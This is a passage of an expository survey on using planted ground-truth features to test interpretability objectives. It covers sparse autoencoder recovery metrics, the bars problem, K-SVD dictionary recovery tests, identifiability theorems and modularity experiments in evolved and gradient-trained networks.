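# Planted ground-truth features as tests of training objectives meant to make neural networks interpretable

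## What planted features are and how recovery is measured

A neural network computes by passing lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. Researchers can record these numbers easily, but they often don't know what the numbers represent. Some interpretability researchers try to make this easier to work out by adding an interpretability-inducing objective during training. This is a loss, penalty or constraint meant to give the network parts that each correspond to one separate, understandable thing. Researchers apply it either to the network itself or to a second, smaller network trained on the first one's activations.

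It is hard to check whether a training objective has made a network interpretable. Training lowers a loss, which is only a proxy for the property researchers want. A loss that rewards sparse activity (few units on at a time) can fall even when the active units mean nothing in particular. In a network trained on natural data, nobody can tell whether this has happened, because there is no independent record of the right answer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether their method was working, and reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had found nothing satisfactory. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that because the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers score a method by indirect signs, such as how well a simple classifier works on the parts it learned.

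The way round this is to build a case with a known answer. The experimenter plants features in some data or in a small model, trains with the objective under test without giving the training procedure access to those features, and then compares the learned features with the planted ones. The agreement between them is called recovery. Researchers have tested objectives this way since at least 1990.

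Most of the work uses one of three families of training objective. Sparse coding objectives train a network to rebuild each input from a few active parts, and the experimenter plants a set of directions whose sparse sums make up the data. Disentanglement objectives start from the idea that "a few explanatory factors of variation" generate real-world data (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*). The experimenter plants these factors, usually as the settings (shape, position, colour) from which a program draws each image. Modularity objectives push a network towards parts that each do one subtask largely alone, and the experimenter plants a task that divides into subtasks in a known way.

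### Data made from known directions

Sparse coding has the simplest planted data and the most precise vocabulary. The usual model is

x = Dc + b

Here x is one data vector, standing in for a network's activations on one input. The columns of the matrix D are the true directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length one. The list c holds one coefficient per feature, nearly all of them zero, and b is a fixed offset.

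To make a dataset, the experimenter first draws D, typically by picking random points on the unit sphere, and keeps it fixed. In each sample, each feature fires at random with a set probability. Every feature that fires gets a strength, and the sample is the sum of the firing features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a large benchmark built on this recipe, draws the strengths from a bell curve and sets any negative value to zero. *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, from the documentation of the open-source library SAELens, gives a beginner's version with 16 perpendicular features in 32 dimensions, each firing on a quarter of the samples. The learner receives only the vectors x, while the experimenter keeps D and c as the answer key.

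### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Sixteen features in 32 dimensions have plenty of room. Real networks probably don't leave so much. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues set out the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. A space of m dimensions holds only m mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature has to overlap with others. The price shows up when someone tries to read feature i off the activations by projecting them onto its direction. Leaving out the offset, the projection gives

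dᵢ · x = cᵢ + Σ cⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ), summed over all other features j

The sum is interference. It has few non-zero terms when few features fire at once, and each term is small when the directions are nearly perpendicular. Sparsity therefore lets a space hold more features than it has dimensions while keeping interference low. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a geometric result showing that exponentially more directions fit into a space if they can be slightly off perpendicular. To plant superposition, the experimenter gives D more columns than rows, for instance 32 features in 16 dimensions.

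Writing x as Dc + b assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Elhage and colleagues point out that a feature can still be a very complicated function of the input ("this text is sarcastic"), and that only the step from features to activations has to be a weighted sum.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is true of real networks, partly because they mean different things by it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, and finding a direction for one concept in one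 model tells you little about other concepts or models.

The direction's role is also ambiguous. It might be a constant offset between two activations, a linear readout that detects a property, or one term in a sum. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that these behave differently under a change of coordinates and so are different claims. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) similarly distinguishes linear representation (the features add up) from linear accessibility (a linear readout recovers them).

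Data of the form Dc + b satisfies the adding-up claim by construction, for every feature, but interference between features still prevents a clean linear readout. If a method fails a planted test on such data, the failure may be due to interference, but not to features failing to add up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their test a "controlled lower-bound test" because a method that fails where the hypothesis holds exactly is unlikely to work where it may not hold.

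### The sparse autoencoder

The method under test is nowadays usually a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that takes in an activation vector, turns it into a longer list of numbers of which most are zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = ReLU(E(x − a) + e)

x̂ = Wz + a

E and e are the encoder's weights and bias, and a is an offset that the encoder and decoder share. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a learned hidden unit, and the matching column of W is that latent's direction. W is the SAE's learned dictionary, the counterpart of the planted D. An SAE usually has more latents than x has entries because it is meant to separate features that share dimensions.

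The basic loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the SAE's reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty on the summed sizes of the latents' activations, weighted by λ. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each input (TopK). Classical sparse coding has the same two-term objective, but it solves a new optimisation problem to find z for every input. An SAE computes z in one pass, which takes much less computation but, as O'Neill and colleagues stress, may be less accurate.

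If the columns of W had no fixed length, training could double every column and halve every activation. This would halve the penalty in the loss without changing the reconstruction or learning anything. O'Neill and colleagues prevent this by giving each column length one, which is common practice.

D does not appear in the loss. Training compares x̂ with x, and researchers hope that a sparse decomposition of the data will match the planted one.

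### Which differences do not count

If the loss were only the squared error, one could mix the latents by any invertible matrix B, replacing W with WB and z with B⁻¹z, and get exactly the same reconstruction. Infinitely many dictionaries would have the same loss, so there would be no reason to expect training to find the true one. (This ignores the ReLU, which restricts the mixing somewhat.) Yao and colleagues point out that a sparsity penalty on the individual latents limits the mixing to signed permutations, which can reorder the latents and flip their signs.

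The remaining ambiguities are harmless. The order of the columns in D is arbitrary, and shuffling them along with their coefficients gives the same data. Doubling a column's length and halving its coefficient also leaves the data unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both. No method could recover the order, lengths or signs from the data, so no fair score should depend on them. Whether the data determine everything else is the question of identifiability, which theorems answer under stated conditions.

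Ignoring sign is the hardest of the three to justify. A flipped latent can represent the same feature only if coefficients can be negative, and an SAE with a ReLU never produces a negative activation. If the planted coefficients are all positive as well, a latent pointing in the opposite direction cannot stand in for its feature. Some common scores take the absolute value of the match and so do not penalize a flipped latent, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign.

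### The scores

Two quantities describe an SAE without any reference to the answer key, so researchers can also compute them on real networks. Explained variance is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

and equals 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the mean. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. With planted data the experimenter can compare it with the average number of features that really fired. Neither quantity says whether the latents are the right ones, and a high explained variance can coexist with poor recovery, as Korznikov and colleagues found.

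Recovery scores compare directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) comes from Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). It takes each true feature's cosine similarity to the most similar latent and averages these values over the true features. Because each feature is matched to its most similar latent, the order of the latents doesn't matter. The score also works if the SAE has more latents than there are features, because the surplus latents don't enter the average.

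This convenience is also a weakness, because one latent can be the best match for several features and useless latents don't lower the score. The direction of the comparison matters too. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a post comparing two SAEs with each other, warns that starting the best-match calculation from the other dictionary gives different numbers.

The mean correlation coefficient, MCC, closes the first loophole by pairing latents and features one to one. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took it over from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals:

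MCC = (1/m) × the largest possible sum of |cos(wⱼ, dᵢ)| over one-to-one pairings

where wⱼ is a latent's direction and m is the smaller of the two dictionary sizes. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing. (Some authors mean a slightly different thing by the same name. O'Neill and colleagues use statistical correlation in place of cosine, and apply it to the activations as well as to the directions.)

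MCC also has a weakness when the SAE is small, because it doesn't count the features left unmatched. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for a planted dictionary of 16,384 features, reasoning that SAEs on real language models are always too narrow. At most a quarter of the features can then be matched to a latent. If every latent matched its feature perfectly, MCC would be 1 even though the SAE had missed three quarters of the dictionary.

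Recovery scores are easier to interpret alongside the score that random directions would get. Two random directions in m dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√m, which is 0.35 in the eight dimensions that O'Neill and colleagues use for most of their synthetic experiments and 0.04 in the 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench. Choosing the best match from many latents raises the chance score. Sixteen random latents would get an MMCS of roughly 0.6 in eight dimensions, but that score would be far above chance in 768.

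A latent has to fire at the right times as well as point in the right direction, so researchers also treat it as a detector of its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was present. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fired. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both precision and recall are high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average it over all latents.

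### A worked example

Take two true features in the plane, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and an SAE whose two latents point along (0.949, 0.316) and (0, 1). The cosine similarities are:

| | Latent (0.949, 0.316) | Latent (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature (1, 0) | 0.949 | 0 |
| Feature (0.8, 0.6) | 0.949 | 0.6 |

The latent (0.949, 0.316) lies halfway between the two features. It is the best match for both, with a cosine similarity of 0.949 to each, so MMCS is about 0.95. That looks like near-perfect recovery, although neither feature has a latent of its own.

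MCC can match the halfway latent to only one feature. If that feature is (1, 0), then (0.8, 0.6) is matched to the other latent with a similarity of 0.6, and the average is about 0.77. The opposite pairing averages 0.47. MCC is the higher of the two averages, and most of the gap between MMCS and MCC comes from MMCS using the halfway latent twice.

Suppose, in the same example, that each feature fires on one input in ten, always with strength 1, and that the two never fire together. With the best non-negative activations, the latents reconstruct (0.8, 0.6) exactly, using both of them, and reconstruct (1, 0) as (0.9, 0.3), using only the halfway latent. Explained variance is 0.94. The halfway latent fires for both features, so it detects either one with a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The latent (0, 1) fires exactly when (0.8, 0.6) is present, so its F1 for that feature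 is 1, even though it points 53 degrees away from it.

So one small dictionary scores 0.94, 0.95, 0.77 or (averaging the two F1 scores) 0.83, depending on how recovery is measured. The true dictionary would have a lower loss, in both squared error and penalty, so a well-trained SAE should not end up with these latents. But the example is still a reason to be wary of any recovery claim that gives only one of these scores.

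### Four places to put the answer

So far, the features have been planted in synthetic data vectors that imitate a network's activations. The experimenter controls the data completely and knows each feature's direction and every time it fires. But the test leaves out any property of real activations that the experimenter forgot to imitate.

In images, the experimenter plants factors by using a program that draws each picture from a list of settings, such as shape, size and position. Moving a square across the frame changes the pixels nonlinearly, so there is no true direction in pixel space to compare with a learned one. Experimenters instead compare the learned variables with each image's known settings, and recovery means that each learned variable tracks one setting across many images.

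Planting structure in a task gives a looser ground truth. For example, the experimenter might train one network to do two unrelated jobs at once and check whether it develops a separate part for each. The experimenter knows how the task divides, but a network can do both jobs with weights that mix the two. The known division is therefore the result the training objective should produce, and a network trained without that objective may not contain it.

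An experimenter can plant ground truth in a network's weights by setting them by hand or by training the network to follow a prescribed mechanism. The experimenter then knows which parts do what. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention InterpBench, a collection of such semi-synthetic transformers (the architecture behind language models). It is used to test methods that look for circuits, the chains of parts that carry out a computation.

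Some experiments fall between these cases. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the experimenter chooses the input features, but the network learns how to represent them in fewer dimensions. The network first multiplies the input by a matrix, and each column of that matrix is the direction the network learned for one feature. The experimenter can therefore read these directions from the weights without having planted them.

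## Bars, random dictionaries and the first recovery theorems, 1990 to 2012

### The bars problem

In 1990, Peter Földiák introduced the bars problem, an early planted test that researchers still use. He was interested in how the brain might form a useful representation of its surroundings, and he wanted a small network to learn one without labels.

Each image is a grid of 8 × 8 black or white pixels. It can contain any of sixteen lines, eight horizontal and eight vertical, each spanning the grid. Each line appears with probability 1/8, independently of the others, so an image contains two lines on average. A pixel is white if any line passes through it, and it is no brighter where two lines cross, so an image is not quite the sum of its lines. *A robust biologically plausible implementation of ICA-like learning* (Gerhard, Savin and Triesch, 2009) accordingly calls the problem a classical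 nonlinear task for independent component analysis.

Földiák's network has 16 output units. Each receives input from all 64 pixels and can inhibit the other output units. Write xⱼ for pixel j, yᵢ for the output of unit i (1 if it fires, 0 if not) and p for a target firing rate. After each image, the network changes three sets of numbers:

- weights from pixels: Δqᵢⱼ = β yᵢ (xⱼ − qᵢⱼ)
- weights between units: Δwᵢⱼ = −α (yᵢyⱼ − p²)
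- firing thresholds: Δtᵢ = γ (yᵢ − p)

α, β and γ are small step sizes. When a unit fires, its pixel weights move towards the current image. Two independent units would fire together at a rate of p², and any pair that exceeds this rate comes to inhibit each other, which pushes the units towards different patterns. A unit that fires too often gets a higher threshold. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) trace a long series of later sparse coding networks back to this combination of inhibition between units and Hebbian learning (strengthening the connections between things that are active together).

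The network succeeds if each unit's weights, displayed as an image, show a single line and every line has its own unit. Földiák's network managed this, but the test is easy in some respects. Parallel lines never overlap, and a horizontal and a vertical line share only one of their eight pixels, so their cosine similarity is 1/8. With 16 features in 64 dimensions, there is no superposition. Földiák also built part of the answer into the network by giving it one unit per line and setting p to 1/8. So the result shows the rules can find independent causes if someone already knows how many there are and how often each one occurs.

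### Control images before natural ones

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), were also studying the brain. They asked why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to small, oriented patches of light and dark, and proposed that a sparse code for natural scenes would have this form. Their algorithm minimises

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

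where I is an image and the outer sum in the first term runs over its pixels. The φᵢ are basis functions, which are dictionary directions drawn as pictures, and the aᵢ are their coefficients. σ is a scaling constant and S is a penalty that grows with the size of a coefficient. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, including |x| and log(1 + x²), and got similar results. With |x| this is essentially the loss that sparse autoencoders inherited.

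For each image, the algorithm holds the basis functions fixed and finds the coefficients that minimize E. It then adjusts the basis functions slightly to reduce the average of E over many images.

Before using photographs, Olshausen and Field ran the algorithm on three sets of artificial images with known components. The first set used single pixels that lit up independently. The second used gratings, which are stripes that fill the whole image. The third used Gabor functions, which are small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges. The Gabor functions overlapped enough not to be perpendicular. Starting from random basis functions, the algorithm recovered the components each time, as judged by eye from pictures of the results.

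They then trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Most became small, oriented and tuned to one scale, much like the simple cells.

Photographs come with no answer key, so without the controls a sceptic could say that the algorithm produces small oriented stripes whatever images it gets. The controls rule this out. Single pixels have a position but no orientation, gratings have an orientation but no position, and the same algorithm found both. The shape of the learned functions must therefore depend on the images. (Olshausen and Field themselves say only that the tests confirm that the algorithm can discover sparse structure.)

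However, the controls can't show that photographs are sparse sums of such patches. In a photograph, near objects hide far ones instead of adding to them, but the algorithm would still return whichever dictionary gave the lowest E. The resemblance to simple cells independently supports a claim about the brain, but it doesn't settle how the images arose.

### The K-SVD protocol

By the 2000s, engineers were learning dictionaries, whose columns they call atoms, for practical tasks such as compressing images and filling in missing pixels. They wanted a score to compare competing algorithms, since judging pictures by eye was no longer enough. Kreutz-Delgado, Murray and colleagues (2003) had already tested their algorithms on synthetic signals in *Dictionary Learning Algorithms for Sparse Representation*. The version of this test that became widely used came from Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006),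 in *K-SVD*.

The K-SVD algorithm looks for a dictionary D and coefficients X that minimise ‖Y − DX‖², where the columns of Y are the signals and each signal may use at most T atoms. It alternates between two steps:

1. With D fixed, it chooses atoms for each signal. The usual method is orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which adds the most useful atom, refits the coefficients and repeats until it has T atoms.
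2. It then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the signals that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and finds the single direction that best fits the remainder. A singular value decomposition (SVD) gives this direction and the new coefficients together.

The recovery test had these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Planted dictionary | 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions, each of length one |
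| Signals | 1,500 |
| Atoms per signal | 3, chosen at random, with uniformly distributed coefficients |
| Noise | none, or white Gaussian noise at 30, 20 or 10 dB |
| Starting dictionary | a selection of the signals |
| Iterations | at most 80 |
| Trials | 50 |
| An atom counts as recovered if | 1 − \|cosine with the closest learned atom\| is below 0.01 |

The signal has ten times the power of the noise at 10 dB and a thousand times at 30 dB. To meet the threshold, a learned atom must lie within about 8 degrees of the planted one, which a random direction in 20 dimensions would essentially never do. As with MMCS, one learned atom can count for several planted ones, but this is almost harmless here because those planted atoms would have to lie within about 16 degrees of each other. A learned atom that is 9 degrees off counts as a miss, just as a perpendicular one does.

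Aharon and colleagues compared K-SVD with an algorithm by Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues and with the method of optimal directions (MOD), which refits the whole dictionary at once by least squares. MOD had the same starting point and the same OMP step as K-SVD. Aharon and colleagues report that K-SVD did best, but they give the recovery rates only as a graph. They add that the Kreutz-Delgado algorithm came closer to K-SVD with a smaller dictionary and more iterations.

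Their shorter paper, *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, does give figures for a different test, which used 30 atoms in 20 dimensions and 1,000 signals, each combining seven atoms. K-SVD recovered 94 to 100 percent of the atoms when the signal-to-noise ratio was 20 dB or higher. An earlier method had reached similar rates with three to five times as many iterations.

Irofti and Dumitrescu (2015), in *Overcomplete Dictionary Learning with Jacobi Atom Updates*, repeated the 50-atom test with three, four and five atoms per signal. For approximate K-SVD, a faster version that estimates the SVD, the average percentages of atoms recovered were:

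| Atoms per signal | 10 dB | 20 dB | 30 dB | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86 | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| 4 | 70 | 93 | 92 | 92 |
| 5 | 12 | 93 | 93 | 95 |

Heavy noise does little damage to recovery with three atoms per signal but ruins it with five. Irofti and Dumitrescu ran 81 iterations with three atoms per signal and 225 with five, and the denser signals also contain more examples of each atom, so the slight rise down the last column doesn't mean that denser signals make recovery easier.

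The test became standard because it takes little compute, anyone can recreate the data from a short description, and it gives one number per method. *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (2010) adapted it to atoms that occur in groups, keeping the 50 trials and the 0.01 threshold. *Learning Dictionary From Signals under Global Sparsity Constraint* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reused the 50-atom, 1,500-signal version to compare its method with K-SVD and MOD.

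K-SVD gets a lot of help in this test. It is given the number of features to look for, as Földiák's network was, and the number in each signal, which is always exactly three. Meng and colleagues point out that the number of atoms varies between real image patches, since a patch of texture may need many and a patch of plain background very few. The number of signals matters too. In a similar test in *ℓ₁-K-SVD* (2014), K-SVD recovered fewer than 20 percent of the atoms from only 200 signals.

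The test can also fail to separate methods that differ in practice. Irofti and Dumitrescu, who call dictionary recovery a "mostly academic" problem, compared algorithms that update atoms one at a time with versions that update them all in parallel. The two kinds scored about the same on recovery, but the parallel versions reconstructed real images clearly better.

### When the data determine the dictionary

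A recovery rate describes one algorithm on one kind of data, while identifiability theorems concern what the data themselves determine.

Suppose three planted atoms in three dimensions point along the x, y and z axes. If every sample uses one atom, the data lie on three lines, and the dictionary can be read off a plot. If every sample uses two atoms, the data lie on three flat planes (xy, xz and yz). The atoms are no longer marked by lines of points, but each one lies along the line where two planes cross, so the dictionary is still recoverable.

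If every sample uses all three atoms, the data fill the space. The sample (2, 1, 3) is a sum of three atoms along the axes, but it is also a sum of three atoms along any other three directions that don't lie in one plane. If the coefficients follow the same bell curve centred on zero, the cloud of data is round and looks the same however the axes are rotated, so no method could find the planted directions, even with infinitely many samples. (A similar freedom to rotate lies behind the later impossibility theorem for disentanglement.) Coefficients with another distribution can leave a clue. Uniform ones, for example, would give a cube whose edges run parallel to the atoms. But a method that relies on sparsity alone would still fail, because no sample is sparse.

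In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) generalize the argument from crossing planes. Suppose each sample uses at most k atoms, and no two different combinations of at most k atoms produce the same vector. For a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, this means that any 2k atoms must be linearly independent, so the space needs at least 2k dimensions. Given enough suitably varied samples, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces them all with at most k atoms each must be the planted one, up to order and scale, regardless of the algorithm used to find it.

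The theorem needs enough samples from the different combinations of atoms. Fifty atoms form 19,600 combinations of three, but the K-SVD test has only 1,500 signals. The theorem also assumes noiseless samples, a restriction that *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) later addressed.

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, need far fewer samples but prove a weaker result. They study minimising the total absolute size of the coefficients while reproducing the data exactly. Their sample-size result is for a basis, which has as many atoms as dimensions, and it requires the atoms to be sufficiently incoherent, meaning roughly that they don't point in similar directions. Each coefficient is zero with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and is otherwise drawn from a normal distribution. With about CK log K samples,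 where K is the number of atoms and C is a constant, the planted basis is very likely to be a local minimum, meaning that no small change to it lowers the total. A very different dictionary might still have a lower total, and the theorem gives no method for getting close to the planted one.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, close both gaps for square dictionaries, which have n atoms in n dimensions. They allow any invertible dictionary and assume random sparse coefficients. On the order of n log n samples are enough to determine the answer uniquely, and they give an algorithm that provably finds it in polynomial time if the coefficients are sparse enough.

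The argument requires the dictionary D to be invertible. If Y = DX, every row of X, which lists one atom's coefficients across all the samples, is then a weighted sum of the rows of Y. Mixing several rows of X generally gives a list with more non-zero entries. The rows of X are therefore the sparsest lists that can be made from the rows of Y, and the algorithm searches for them. This fails with 50 atoms in 20 dimensions, because weighted sums of Y's 20 rows generally can't produce all 50 rows of X. Meng and colleagues object that dictionaries in real applications are generally not square and invertible.

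So none of these sample-size guarantees covers the K-SVD test or superposition. For those cases, researchers at the time had only their experiments and the uniqueness theorem, which requires an enormous number of samples.

### Three reasons for failed recovery

An algorithm can miss the planted dictionary because the data don't determine it, because a different dictionary gives a lower value of the training objective, or because the optimiser (the procedure that searches for the minimum) gets stuck. Each problem needs a different remedy. If the data don't determine the dictionary, more varied or sparser data may help, but a better optimiser won't. If a different dictionary gives a lower value of the objective, a better optimiser can make recovery worse.

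The cloud of samples that use all three atoms doesn't determine the planted dictionary, but an objective can also go wrong when the data do determine it. One example has four perpendicular atoms, d₁ to d₄, in four dimensions. Each sample is the sum of two of them, with strengths that vary slightly around 1. Given enough samples of every pair, only the planted dictionary can reproduce every sample using just two atoms.

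Replacing d₂ with a merged atom s = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 can lower the total absolute size of the coefficients, which is the score used here to compare the dictionaries. The sum d₁ + d₂ has a total of 2 with the planted atoms but only about 1.41 with s. When d₂ appears without d₁, its total is 1 with the planted atoms and about 2.41 with the merged dictionary, which has to represent it as √2 s − d₁. The merged dictionary therefore has the lower total if d₂ appears with d₁ more than about 2.4 times as often as without it, and a perfect optimiser would then not return the planted dictionary. Gribonval and Schnass exclude this case by assuming that atoms occur independently.

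Limiting the number of atoms per sample, as K-SVD does, would avoid this error, because the merged dictionary needs three atoms to make d₂ + d₃. But Schnass (2013) needs other assumptions to show that the planted dictionary is a local minimum of K-SVD's objective, in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*. She assumes that the dictionary is a tight frame, meaning that its atoms together cover every direction equally, and that the coefficients come from a symmetric random distribution.

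Optimisers can fail even when the objective is sound. Aharon and colleagues warn that K-SVD can get trapped in local minima. They got better results by replacing atoms that few signals used, and by removing one of any pair that had become nearly identical. Pali and Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, studied a related algorithm and found that it seems unable to leave certain wrong dictionaries, which contain atoms that point in very similar directions. When they replaced such atoms with carefully chosen candidates, the algorithm recovered the full dictionary in all their synthetic experiments, so the data must have contained enough information to recover it.

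With planted data, the experimenter can check more directly by comparing the training loss of the true dictionary with that of the learned one. If the learned dictionary has a higher loss, the optimiser has missed a better solution. If it has a lower loss, a wrong dictionary scores better than the true one on that sample, though more data might change this. If the losses are equal but the dictionaries differ, the objective does not distinguish between them on that data.

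Irofti and Dumitrescu's noiseless signals suit this check well. The planted dictionary reproduces them perfectly with three atoms each, so its loss is zero, the lowest possible. Approximate K-SVD still missed 11 percent of the atoms. Any run that ended with a loss above zero must have failed in the optimisation, and Irofti and Dumitrescu suspect the step that chooses atoms for each signal. The drop in recovery to 12 percent at 10 dB is harder to explain. With that much noise, the planted dictionary no longer has zero loss, and a wrong one might fit the noisy signals better. We can't tell from the recovery rate alone whether the optimiser or the objective was at fault.

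## Networks trained on tasks with known modules, 2005 to 2025

Unlike with planted dictionaries, a network can perfectly perform a task built from planted modules without containing those modules. Researchers therefore needed a training objective that favours separate modules and a way to tell whether the modules the network learned were the planted ones.

### The retina task

Kashtan and Alon introduced a much-studied example in 2005, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. A small network receives eight inputs representing the pixels of a retina. Some patterns on the left four pixels count as an object, as do some slightly different patterns on the right four. The network has to output "true" when both sides contain an object. Each side is a separate subproblem, and the network only needs to combine the two answers at the end.

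Kashtan and Alon trained their networks by simulated evolution, which repeatedly copies the better networks with random changes. They kept switching between goals built from the same subproblems, such as "an object on both sides" and "an object on either side", and didn't select for modularity. Modular networks evolved under switching goals but not under a fixed one. Kashtan and Alon suggested that switching guides the population towards networks that are close to a solution for every goal. But Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting Old Skills*, note that the effect appears only at certain rates of switching and can fail to appear in other types of network.

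Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised networks for the sum of the squared lengths of all their connections. Selection always favoured accuracy, and about a quarter of the time it also favoured a smaller penalty.

They measured modularity with a standard score, Q. An algorithm looks for the division of the network into modules that makes this sum as large as possible:

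Q = Σ (share of connections inside the module − share expected by chance), summed over modules

The chance term for a module is the fraction of all connections that start at its nodes, multiplied by the fraction that end at them. If a network consists of two equal halves with no connections between them, each half contains half of the connections, compared with a quarter expected by chance. The two differences of a quarter add up to a score of 0.5.

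Q doesn't use the answer key, so Clune and colleagues added two checks that do. For the first, they split each network into two modules at the highest Q and looked at whether the left and right pixels fell on different sides. For the second, they looked for a pair of nodes whose outputs perfectly answered the left and right subproblems. They ran 50 trials of 25,000 generations under each condition:

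| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right pixels in different modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| A node for each subproblem | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |

The connection cost clearly helped, but nearly half of the networks that evolved under it did not split along the planted division. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that cannot be divided, in which the network reports whether any four pixels are on. The connection cost raised Q there too, though not as much. Because the cost makes networks look somewhat modular whatever the task, only checks against the planted division, not a high Q, can show that the modules are the right ones.

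The layout of the retina might also have produced the modules, because the left and right pixels were on opposite sides and a penalty on connection length could separate them whatever the task was. When Clune and colleagues shuffled the positions of the inputs, median Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the original result. Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of length, also produced modular networks.

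They then searched for the most accurate network at each combination of cost and modularity, and found networks with perfect accuracy throughout the range. The task therefore does not determine the wiring, much as non-sparse samples do not determine a dictionary, and the connection cost selects one kind of solution. Among perfect networks below a certain cost, those with lower cost were more modular.

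The modular networks also adapted faster. After the task changed from "both sides" to "either side", networks evolved with the cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, while the others needed 65.

### Penalising long connections

Evolution is slow for large networks, which researchers train by gradient descent. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, carried the connection cost over to this setting and called the method brain-inspired modular training. They give every neuron a position in space, with each layer in a row, and minimise

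L = L_task + λ Σ d |w|

where w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Biases carry a similar penalty.) If all the lengths were equal, this would be the ordinary sparsity penalty on weights. With unequal lengths, a long connection has to reduce the task loss more to be worth keeping.

Gradient descent changes weights but not the positions of neurons, so it can leave two strongly connected neurons far apart. Every few hundred steps, the method tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer and keeps the swaps that shorten the wiring. Each neuron keeps all its connections when it moves, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes.

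Liu and colleagues planted structure by choosing formulas with known parts:

| Planted structure | Formula | Loss without the method | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄), y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³ | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Shared features | y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₁² + x₂², y₃ = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| An intermediate step | y = √I, where I = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)² | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |

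For the first formula, the network split into two parallel modules, one using only x₂ and x₄ and the other only x₁ and x₃. For the second, one layer had just three active neurons, which corresponded to the three squares. For the third, a layer had a single active neuron, whose activation closely followed I. The penalty made the loss about eight times higher on the second formula and eleven times higher on the third, though both losses stayed small.

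These matches are convincing, but Liu and colleagues judged most of them by eye, from diagrams in which thicker lines mean larger weights. They note that the networks look sparse partly because the thinnest lines are invisible. They also don't report how often repeated runs succeeded on the formulas, so it is hard to say how reliable the method is.

In another task, Liu and colleagues trained a network to combine the 24 permutations of four objects. Each permutation can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, and earlier work suggested that networks use such matrices to solve the task. After training, exactly nine units of the input representation were active, the same as the number of entries in the matrix. But the best linear transformation from the matrices to the learned representation left a squared error equal to 56 percent of the representation's total squared size. Liu and colleagues concluded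 that the representation is at least partly nonlinear.

In a third task, addition modulo 59, the diagram showed that the wiring had separated into three modules, or branches. Removing any one branch cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters in a majority vote, but two voters who agree would still win without the third. The drop in accuracy therefore suggests that each branch supplies something the others lack and that none does a useful job by itself.

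### Clusters fixed in advance

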